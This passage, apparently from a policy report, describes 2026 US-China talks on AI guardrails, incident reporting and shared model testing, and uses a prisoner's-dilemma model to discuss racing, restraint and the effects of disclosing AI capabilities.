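In 2026 the two governments also began to discuss shared dangers. Trump and Xi Jinping talked about AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). When Xi visited the White House in September, he called for safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026). They still agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments.

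Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later the United States issued new rules restricting remote access to advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

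The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that neither their content nor a timetable had been announced. Trump had long argued that regulation would help China win, and the reason for his change of position is not documented. KJZZ mentions a series of technology outages in the United States and voters' opposition to data centres, so news about AI capabilities need not have been the cause.

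Shared testing methods and incident alerts could help both countries, whichever is ahead. But an alert could reveal a capability when only an advanced system could have caused the incident, so a government might stay silent. If Carnegie and Carson are right, a government that reports its own accident privately to one rival risks less imitation than one that reports it publicly.

### Calls to slow down

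Fudenberg and Koh write that Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for developers to pace their progress, and that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. A July statement by 1,386 employees of AI companies had already urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. The executives' support is documented, but it is still an inference that any of them would slow down if the others did.

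Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country's choice to race affects whether its rival races. They describe the usual view, which treats an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If the rival's choice is fixed, racing always gives the higher payoff. But suppose the rival races 90 per cent of the time if you race, and 20 per cent of the time if it sees you hold back. The expected payoff is then 2.2 for racing and 2.4 for holding back. Holding back loses this advantage if the rival can't see your restraint, or if it would race at least 27 per cent of the time anyway. Public statements by executives do not reveal these percentages.

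### What would have happened under secrecy

It is hard to know how these races would have gone without the disclosures, because rivals who are told nothing still form beliefs. The US Air Force overestimated a weak rival, and Flyorov correctly guessed what the Allies were doing. Without Sputnik, the United States might have spent less on space, or it might have believed an even larger Soviet boast.

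Collecting more examples may not show how often disclosures cause rivals to rush, because people mostly record the dramatic cases. Suppose developers announce 30 new capabilities, and a rival rushes after 3 of the announcements but changes nothing after the other 27. Reporters write about the 3 but not the 27, because companies rarely announce that their plans are unchanged. A history based on the news reports would suggest that announcements always cause haste, although rivals rushed after only one in ten. Even a record of all 30 would not show how many of the 3 rivals would have rushed anyway.
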